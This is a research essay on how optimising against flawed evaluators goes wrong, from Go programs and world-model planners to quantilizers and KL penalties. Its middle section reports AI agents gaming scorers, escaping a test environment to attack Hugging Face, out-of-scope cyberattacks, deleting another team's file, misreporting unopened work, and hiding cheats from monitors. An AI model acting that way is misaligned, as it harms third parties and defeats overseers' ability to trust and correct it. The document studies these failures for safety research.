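| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
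| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search consistently made KataGo harder to beat, but this defence required a lot of computation. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware, and KataGo still lost most of its games. The results for one and ten million visits come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. Comparisons between the defences are rough, because each faced a different opponent and the vision transformer was already a weaker player.

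The defended programs nearly always beat the opponents they had trained against, but they lost to new opponents that used variations of the same idea, even though a human who understands one variation can easily handle the rest. Since changing the network's architecture didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that plays only against copies of itself may seldom encounter positions it misjudges in this way.

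These results bear on Turner's claim that nobody will build an evaluator secure against an actor of similar intelligence. A program that loses to amateurs won reliably against an evaluator that outplays every human, so the evaluator's greater capability did not protect it. But the attacker had large advantages, because it could play unlimited practice games against a copy of the evaluator that never learned from its defeats.

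Some evidence also supports Shah's view that an evaluator only needs to withstand the particular agent it faces. After the nine rounds of defence, one newly trained opponent won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took much less compute than finding it, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

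### Plans that work only in the model

A Go program can work out exactly what each move will do from the rules of the game. A robot usually has no such rules, so engineers train a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. A planner then searches for actions with good predicted results, and may choose ones whose results the model predicts too favourably. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as safe if it never reverses the true order of two policies, and proves that any case of exploiting a model can be recast as one of exploiting a reward.

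Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by running plans in a simulator after each round of search. In their Wall task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms to reach a place shown in a picture. The planner generates 300 sequences of actions, and the world model predicts where each will lead. The planner keeps the 30 whose predicted endings are closest to the picture, generates 300 new ones similar to them, and repeats. Here U is the predicted closeness to the goal, and V is whether the plan succeeds in the simulator.

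The predicted results kept improving as the planner searched, but success peaked after 11 rounds. By round 30, the planner was failing 52% of the problems it had solved in some earlier round.

| Method on the Wall task | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard planner, 11 rounds | 56% |
| Standard planner, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Standard planner, 60 rounds | 28% |
| 30 rounds, actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
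| 30 rounds, penalty when several models disagree | 61% |
| 30 rounds, penalty when actions don't match predicted movement | 76% |
| 30 rounds, model retrained on corrected data | 82% |
| 10 rounds, then a second plan from wherever the first one led | 88% |

Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a mistake in the training data. Each action moved the agent twice as far in the pictures as in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far actions would move it. The planner therefore chose actions that were much too large. The model had passed the usual test on held-out data, which presumably contained the same mistake.

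They also measured how much of a predicted difference between two plans was real. After 10 rounds of search, 85% of the difference appeared in the simulator, but after 20 rounds, only 44% did. By contrast, in the earlier example with bell-curve errors, this share stayed at half however hard the agent searched.

The model's predictions didn't show which plans would fail. Among problems the planner had already solved once, the predicted score separated later failures from successes about as well as chance. Failing plans usually had realistic predicted endings because the planner had selected them for this.

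### Planning more cautiously

A standard precaution is to train several models and penalise plans on which they disagree. This works when the models make different mistakes. On the Wall task, it raised success from 39% to 61%. The gain may have been limited because models trained on the same mislabelled data tend to make the same mistakes.

Tian and colleagues did better with a consistency check. They trained a small network to infer the total of the actions between two successive predicted states, and the planner penalised plans whose actions didn't add up to that total. With the check, success rose to 76% at 30 rounds but was only 65% at 60. The check is part of the score, so a longer search can presumably exploit its mistakes too.

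Caution can also reduce success when the original score is sound. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, while six lost at most 8%. The check raised success in all seven of the first group but brought no significant gain in the other six, and in one of those success fell from 67% to 52%.

Another remedy is to correct the model using the planner's own failures. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot arm whose world model predicted that a cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp had missed. Better search could not fix this, so the researchers ran the planner, recorded what happened, and retrained both the model and the planner. On the harder version of the task, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The researchers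 still could not say when the planner would find new errors to exploit. *CriticJEPA* (2026) leaves the world model unchanged and improves control by changing how the system generates and judges plans, on the view that world models are better critics than targets for optimisation.

### Language models that search with a verifier

Language models can search through chains of reasoning in a similar way. A model writes several possible next steps of a solution, and a second model, the verifier, scores them to decide which to continue. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares this with repeated sampling, in which the model writes many complete solutions. With a sample size of one, guided search was over 20% better in some tests, but it had lost this lead by a sample size of 16. The disadvantage was greater on harder problems.

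Guided search still improved with more samples, but more slowly than repeated sampling, probably because it permanently discards a correct line of reasoning if the verifier scores an early step too low. Both underestimates and overestimates by the verifier therefore harm guided search, whereas best-of-N can still return a correct answer if it underrates one copy and draws another.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports a more favourable result from having a language model write many complete solutions and check them itself. With enough computing power for both, this simple method matched the best results of the time on a range of reasoning benchmarks. A larger search is less dangerous if the evaluator improves along with it.

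### When further search brings new information

KataGo's search uses its network's ratings of positions, but the rules of the game supply the true consequences of each move, so looking ahead can expose a mistake in the network's initial rating. The translation program scores every additional candidate with the same network, so more searching cannot reveal that the network overrates empty translations. The planner on the Wall task also gets no outside correction until it acts. Thirty more rounds of planning inside the model lowered its success from 39% to 28%, while making a second plan after seeing where the first one led raised success from 54% to 88%.

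Training data also matter. KataGo learns from games that its own search produces, so its network is trained on the positions that the search tends to favour, whereas the translation network never saw an empty translation in training. But broad coverage isn't enough if the data are wrong, as on the Wall task, or if an option combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. On another of Tian's tasks, moving a cube, only 3% of the planned actions fell outside the range of the training data, yet the planner still lost 16% of the problems it had solved.

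An adversary can make a rare error common. People had used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness that their adversary found. The adversary, a program trained to find such weaknesses, beat KataGo in nearly every game. In the translation program, complete search leads to the network's worst mistake even without an adversary.

Real feedback also requires that someone can measure V. The rules of Go determine who won, and a simulator shows whether the agent reached the right room. Acting in small steps would let a superintelligent agent check its predictions in a similar way, but not whether it valued the results correctly.

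## Observations of advanced AI systems

Researchers can't inspect a large language model's plans as directly as they can inspect the search of a Go program or a translation program. But they can watch such models work as agents on long tasks, and they often catch them cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

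Those agents were looking for an evaluator's errors, much like the program trained against KataGo. Most reports of cheating are harder to interpret, because a model can cheat without looking for such errors.

### Habits and aims

Suppose a developer trains a coding model by reinforcement learning and scores it on whether its programs pass a set of tests. Sometimes the model marks a difficult test to be skipped and still gets a full score. Each time this happens, training makes the behaviour more likely, until the model routinely skips difficult tests. The training process has selected for behaviour that exploits an error in the evaluator, but the finished model may not compare plans by their scores or even represent that it has a score.

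*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates narrow tricks of this kind from reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The distinction matters for a superintelligent agent because a habit covers only the tricks that training reinforced, while an agent that aims at the score can use all its intelligence to find new ones. Turner's warning about grader optimisation concerns agents with that aim, and a count of cheating incidents doesn't show how many came from it.

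Ordinary good behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the task itself. To tell them apart, someone has to change what the model believes about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

### Following the grader as training continues

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. They used four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. They further trained pairs of copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers, for example, double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In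 the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. A habit the model already had would appear in both copies, so a consistent difference between them shows whose preference the model follows.

The grader's preferences must conflict with the users' preferences. A helpful model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks might conclude that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake.

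The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

On average across 14 coding tests, o3 was more likely to side with the grader at late checkpoints than at early ones, while its behavior in conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

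A further experiment concerned honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then had to either break the promise or fail the task. In each pair of copies, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
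|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Further training made the model more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and less honest under the other belief. A developer whose grader did reward honesty would have seen only the fall in dishonesty, from 24% to 9%, and might have concluded that the model had come to value honesty. Turner's evaluation-child would show the same pattern.

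The early figures should be treated with some caution, because both sets of documents emphasize promises and honesty, and both lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it started. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it was given any documents.

Training models to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared two openly available models with versions that another group had trained to cheat, and measured how far each model's choice of coding style shifted towards the grader's preference. The shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

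This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can train a model to seek its evaluator's approval. It is weaker evidence about whether the model searches over plans, because choosing a style of quotation mark takes no planning. A single learned rule, "do what the grader likes", would produce all these results without any comparison of plans. Whether a model with this rule would also search for the evaluator's worst errors depends on how well it plans, and the experiment didn't vary planning ability separately.

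Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable environments differently, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it score well.

### Cheating rates across models

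Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, allows a rough check of whether greater capability always leads to more exploitation. Gray Swan runs 20 models as agents through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each model cheats. The table gives nine of these rates, some as Faisal reports them.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
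|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models lead the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. Both also have some of the lowest cheating rates in this table. Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are quite uncertain (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but not enough to explain a gap between 4% and 50%.

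So more capable models don't always cheat more often. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Pan and colleagues kept the flawed reward fixed and made the agent more capable, whereas these models also differ in their training, including whatever their developers did to discourage cheating. The table shows that a developer can release a very capable model that seldom cheats in these scenarios, but not what would have happened if capability had grown and the training had otherwise stayed the same.

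Gray Swan's definition also covers more than exploiting an evaluator's error. Besides tampering with the scorer, it includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Carelessness could explain this just as well as the pursuit of a score could.

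A cheating rate doesn't measure how much damage each incident does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned, according to The Decoder, that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate stays constant, because stronger models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. The rate at the bottom of the table is almost eighty times the rate at the top. A future agent that cheated at the lower rate would still be more dangerous in expectation if each of its exploits did more than eighty times the harm.

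Other tests show a less comforting trend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the institute asked OpenAI models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and GPT-6 Astra is an earlier model than the GPT-6.2 Astra that Gray Swan scored. A trend within one family of models can therefore depend on which actions are possible in the test.

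In its work on cheating in cybersecurity evaluations, AISI uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions and label any cheating. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the language model may miss some instances.

The same model can also behave very differently around other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

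A low rate of cheating per agent is less reassuring when agents share their work. If each of 256 agents independently cheated 0.8% of the time, there would be an 87% chance that at least one cheated, and the others could then use the exploit without having to find it themselves. For such a team, the total number of attempts is a better measure of optimisation pressure than the number any one agent makes.

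### Penalising the cheating that people can see

Developers can train a model not to cheat by penalising the cheating they detect. The model's score then depends on the detector, so the model can improve its score by cheating less or by evading the detector.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor useful early in training may miss most cheating later, because training still rewards any cheat the monitor overlooks. They cite studies in which models learned to cheat too subtly for a language-model judge to notice, or tricked the judge by impersonating it. Suppose a model cheats in 30% of its runs and the monitor catches two thirds of those cheats, so it flags 20% of all runs. If, after more training, the model cheats just as often but hides it better, the monitor might flag only 5%. Someone who counted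 only the flagged runs would think cheating had fallen by three quarters.

Hu and colleagues try to avoid giving the model this incentive. When a monitor detects a cheat during training, their method confines what the model learns from that cheat to a designated set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this prevented cheats, including some that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the task. They have tried the method only on small models with simple monitors.

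The low rates in Gray Swan's table could reflect honest work, better concealment or both. They are reassuring to the extent that Gray Swan can detect cheats that the developers' monitors missed.

### Models as judges of their own work

An agent that plans has to evaluate its own ideas, and cheating rates are weak evidence of how well models do this. Epoch AI's tests are better evidence because they use work whose quality is hard to score automatically, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they judge models by the standards they expect of human work.

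In the October round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In the November round, none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for its employees. Hong found that on research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

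A model that relies on its first attempt is doing best-of-N with N equal to 1, so there is no selection pressure, although the model may silently compare some options before it writes. These failures therefore look more like too little selection than overoptimisation. An obvious improvement would be to make the models produce and compare many drafts, which would make the results depend more on the models' judgement of their own work.

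The harm from such a bias would depend on its form. If a model overrates everything it writes by 2 points, the extra points cancel when it compares its own drafts, so a longer search would still find the best of them. The model would err only when comparing its drafts with others' work, for example by choosing its own draft worth 5.5 over a human's worth 7. But if it overrates a feature that varies between its drafts, such as a confident tone, a longer search would favour the drafts with the most of that feature, and V could fall as the number of drafts grew. Epoch's finding is consistent with either form of bias.

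Models also report their own work inaccurately. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared their reports with records of their actions. In two thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those runs (roughly half of the total) it didn't tell the user. The researchers had hidden defects in the files, and agents that gave these misleading reports missed them at nearly twice the rate of agents that opened every file. A person who judged the agents by their reports would overrate many of the worst reviews. The agents need not have intended to deceive anyone, but the errors of an evaluator that relies on such reports depend on the true value, which is the case where theory gives the least reassurance.

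### Tests that are safe to run

All these agents are far weaker than the superintelligent agent that worries theorists, and it is unclear whether better tests could reveal much about such an agent. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They identify what a model of the world must contain to be useful for evaluating the arguments for it, and find that each requirement makes the model considerably more complicated. An environment simple enough to analyse or test safely may therefore lack the features that would make extreme optimisation dangerous.

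One argument holds that a powerful agent would disable anyone who might stop it. A grid world with no people in it can't test that claim, however hard the agent optimises, so a harmless result there is weak evidence against the claim. Suppose someone gives the claim a probability of 50%, and a test is certain to turn out harmless if the claim is false. If the test would also turn out harmless 95% of the time when the claim is true, a harmless result lowers the probability only to 49%. If it would turn out harmless only 20% of the time when the claim is true, a harmless result lowers the probability to 17%.

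This objection is strongest against reassuring results, but researchers can still test some steps of an argument for catastrophe separately. The experiments on o3 bear on whether training makes an agent care about its evaluator's verdict. The ExploitGym incident, which nobody designed as an experiment, shows that agents working together will sometimes look for new ways to deceive a scorer, and will leave their permitted environment. To test the effect of harder search directly, researchers would take one finished model and one fixed evaluator, vary only how long the model thinks or how many plans it compares, and measure V by independent means at each setting.

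Simulation can make the test environment richer without making the test dangerous. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, language models simulated the whole setting, including the targets, so the agent could attempt attacks without harming anyone. But a simulation includes only the consequences that the simulating model generates, and these may be wrong for plans that nobody has tried.

A capable agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found a model that, faced with a conflict between users and a grader, wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. An evaluator who counted only which side it chose would have taken its answer as evidence that it didn't care about the grader.

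## Proofs and tests of weaker optimisation

If searching hard leads an agent to choose plans because of errors in their scores, its designers might build it to search less hard. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues and the HedgeTune method both do this. The stopping rule requires a bound on how wrong the score is, and HedgeTune requires samples of true value. Other proposals keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust, or lower the scores of plans that the evaluator is likely to misjudge.

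### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks a good action at random instead of the best one. It works in four steps.

1. The designers choose a trusted distribution D over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. The agent ranks the actions by their scores U.
3. It keeps the top-ranked actions that together have a probability of q under D, and discards the rest.
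4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D.

With q = 1, the agent imitates D. As q approaches zero, its behaviour approaches taking the highest-scoring action D allows. A simple approximation for q = 0.01 is to draw 10,000 actions from D and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest scores.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it crashes the market. Taylor's guarantee covers harms like this that the score leaves out. An action that survives step 3 has its probability divided by q, and every other action drops to zero. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.) So if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Let C(a) be any cost that is never negative.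 Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[C] ≤ E_D[C]/q.

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the trusted distribution D. Suppose a person would take some harmful action with probability one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it with probability at most one in ten thousand, even if the evaluator gives it the highest score. The designers don't have to know which action is harmful, and the limit stays the same however intelligent the agent becomes, because intelligence changes the ranking but not D or q.

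Best-of-N has a similar limit, since drawing N actions makes any given action at most N times as likely. But a quantilizer with the same limit chooses higher-ranked actions on average. With q = 0.01, its average rank is 0.995, compared with 0.990 for the best of 100 draws. Taylor proved that no rule with the same limit on each action's probability achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

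### Which errors the guarantee covers

A bound on cost doesn't ensure a good result. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what it implies for true value. He assumes that the evaluator overrates the trusted actions by at most k on average, so E_D[X] ≤ k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then demonstrate it. If the evaluator never underrates an action, X is a cost in Taylor's sense, and

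E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q.

Suppose scores under D follow a standard bell curve and k is 0.05.

| q | Average score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

The guarantee is best at a moderate q, but finding that q requires knowing k. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal may be wrong. It also takes the threshold as given and leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust it.

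Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if the evaluator can also underrate actions without limit. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The errors average zero, so the demonstrations look fine. But if the harmful half happens to score slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions. Pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee here. If the hidden harm can't exceed some fixed amount but the hidden benefit has no limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, depending on the numbers, and never from a strategy in between.

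Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where the main danger is hidden harm, and where people's ordinary actions don't rely on large hidden benefits to offset that harm. A narrow engineering task may meet these conditions. They are less likely to hold for an agent with wide influence over the world, since ordinary actions can have large effects, good and bad, that nobody scores.

### Repeated choices

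The guarantee covers a single choice. If an agent makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm under the trusted distribution D, sampling from D causes harm at least once in about 1% of such runs. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause harm in 63% of them.

A quantilizer offers less protection when the harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose a disaster requires three steps in a row, and a person would take each with a probability of 1 in 100. The person would take all three once in a million attempts. But if each step scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 at each step can take all three with certainty. It limits the probability of the sequence to 100 × 100 × 100 times the person's, which here equals 1 and so rules nothing out. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

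The designers could instead have the agent quantilize once, over complete sequences of actions. This restores the factor of 100 for the whole sequence but gives up most of the gain in score. If the agent makes 100 choices whose scores follow independent bell curves, choosing from the top 1% each time raises the total score by about 267 standard deviations of a single choice. Choosing once from the top 1% of complete sequences raises it by about 27. If the agent made ten separate choices, it would have to pick from the top 63% each time to keep the overall factor at 100.

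### When the trusted distribution is bad

A quantilizer's safety depends on D. If the people it imitates would cause a disaster 2% of the time, the bound on the quantilizer's probability of causing one is 200% for q = 0.01, so the disaster could be certain. The designers would also have to learn D from examples, and a learned model is least accurate about rare actions. If the model gives a harmful action a probability of one in a thousand when the true figure is one in a million, the bound rises from 0.01% to 10%.

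Replacing D with a uniform distribution over everything the agent could do would not help, because then no plan would be unusual. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies power-seeking under decision rules that include quantilization over a uniform distribution.

D may also contain no good plan. Even if it contains one, the quantilizer may rarely select it, because the limit on probability applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 selects it with a probability of at most one in ten million. It could select that plan reliably only if q were around one in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow a billion times the ordinary rate of harm.

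Quantilization can still work at such extreme settings if good plans are much more common than the dangerous plans that outrank them. In Armstrong's example, 1 world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and 1 in 10¹²⁰ is a siren world. If the inspectors rank only siren worlds above the acceptable ones, a quantilizer with q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ picks a siren world with probability 1 in 10²⁰. But nobody knows these frequencies for real plans.

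### Tests on three simple tasks

Carey tested quantilizers that learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrations | Score U | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | 3,835 | How far it leans forward | Time upright plus distance |
| Play video pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

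In all three tasks, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent got a high score but a low true value. For example, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents in all three. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer for the hopping robot clearly beat plain imitation, while in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Only one of the three tasks, pinball, met the conditions for the guarantee, yet quantilization helped most with the hopping robot. One likely reason is that the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little data to learn from. The tests support quantilization as a way to avoid the worst results of full optimisation, but they include only one clear case in which it beat copying people. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought,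 a research organisation.

### KL penalties

Developers of language models already use a softer restriction, the penalty for KL divergence. The agent starts from a distribution P₀ and chooses a new distribution P to maximise

λ·E_P[U] − KL(P‖P₀),

where λ sets the optimisation pressure. The solution is the exponential optimiser from Cross and colleagues' railway example, which multiplies each plan's starting probability by e^(λU) and rescales the results.

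Suppose the agent starts with a 60% chance of a useful plan (U = 1, V = 1), a 40% chance of doing nothing (U = 0, V = 0) and a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous plan that the evaluator scores highly (U = 10, V = −100).

| Pressure λ | Chance of disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.17% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.1% | −0.28 |
| 2 | 99% | −99 |

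A little optimisation pressure helps, but doubling it from 0.5 to 1 makes the agent do worse than one that doesn't optimise at all. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would get 0.99 here, with a 0.01% chance of disaster. It uses only the ranking of the plans, so the disastrous plan gets no more weight with a score of 10 than with a score of 2.

KL divergence is also a looser limit, because it averages over plans. Raising one action's probability from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1%, a factor of 10¹⁶, takes about 0.36 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.7 has about the same KL divergence, but it makes no action more than 1.43 times as likely. This is why a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues proved.

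### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues proved that a safe objective for a very capable agent can require a vast amount of information, but they also proved a more hopeful result about agents with a KL penalty. Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that starts by choosing at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The designer can improve on this starting point with any positive amount of information K, however small, because there is always some score with at most K bits of information about V that gives a higher expected true value under some positive pressure λ. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value.

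The proof takes U = ηV + noise, where η is small and the noise is independent of V. A small η makes the score carry as little information as one likes. As λ rises from zero, expected true value initially grows at a rate of

η × (expected variance of V among the starting policies),

which is positive. For example, let there be two starting policies, worth 1 and 0, and let η be 0.1. The variance is 0.25, so the rate is 0.025, and a pressure of λ = 0.1 raises expected true value from 0.5 to about 0.5025.

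The gain can thus be tiny, and the theorem shows only that a suitable score and pressure exist, not how to find them. The proof also uses the most favourable kind of error. For an arbitrary score, the initial rate is the expected covariance of U and V among the starting policies, so optimising a score that tends to favour worse policies does harm from the start. Designers could estimate this covariance by having people judge a sample of ordinary policies. That would show whether a little optimisation helps, but not how much is too much. In the example with the disastrous plan, even a sample of several thousand plans would probably miss the disastrous one.

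### Pessimistic scoring

Quantilizers and KL penalties restrict all departures from ordinary behaviour, including good ones. Pessimistic scoring instead lowers the scores of options that look unfamiliar to the evaluator, and the agent picks the option with the highest corrected score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies this to best-of-N sampling.

Their method adapts a technique that rewards agents for exploring. They trained a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal response to an answer, using ordinary answers that the language model had written to school mathematics questions. The training needed no information about which answers were correct. On familiar kinds of answers the predictor is accurate, so a large prediction error is a sign that an answer is unusual. The corrected score is

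U − λ × (prediction error)²,

with both parts put on a common scale. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
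| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On school mathematics, the penalty removed most of the accuracy loss from searching harder and raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, which compare the combined method's peak accuracy with the reward model's peak and final accuracy, respectively. At N = 512, the combined method was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the reward model alone.

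They had trained the predictor only on school mathematics, so the other two sets tested whether it worked on unfamiliar questions. It did, but the best method on those questions ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar-looking answer. The penalty seems to have helped there largely by overriding a bad evaluator, and a designer can't assume that a bad evaluator will always be so easy to improve on.

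Their examples also suggest that the penalty detects something fairly simple. Of 1,000 answers to a question about laundry, the one the reward model scored highest was long, detailed and wrong, and it was not in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. For a question about a pet shop, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first. If wrong answers often break the format, penalising unusual formatting will improve accuracy without measuring how reliable the evaluator is.

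When the predictor was trained to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's responses, accuracy at N = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of the main method. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's responses more accurately but gave slightly worse results, apparently because they were also accurate on unusual answers and so failed to flag them.

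Yu and colleagues prove, under assumptions they describe as strong, that pessimism beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting where true value is a linear function of an answer's features. A hard enough search can still find plans that look familiar but that the corrected score overrates, as Tian's planner did. For a superintelligent agent, the most valuable plans may also be unfamiliar, in which case a strong penalty on unfamiliarity would rule them out.

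### Changing the score and stopping in time

All these methods keep the same score throughout. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting people revise it while the agent works. People could respond to what they see the agent do, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and look for evidence in the environment of what people want. Nobody would then have to anticipate every loophole. They leave to future work whether such updating would avoid catastrophe.

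Neth thinks the general idea is right, because a score that works well near the present state of the world may stop working further away. Requiring the agent to do well on several scores at once may also help, but they may all omit something that nobody can measure.

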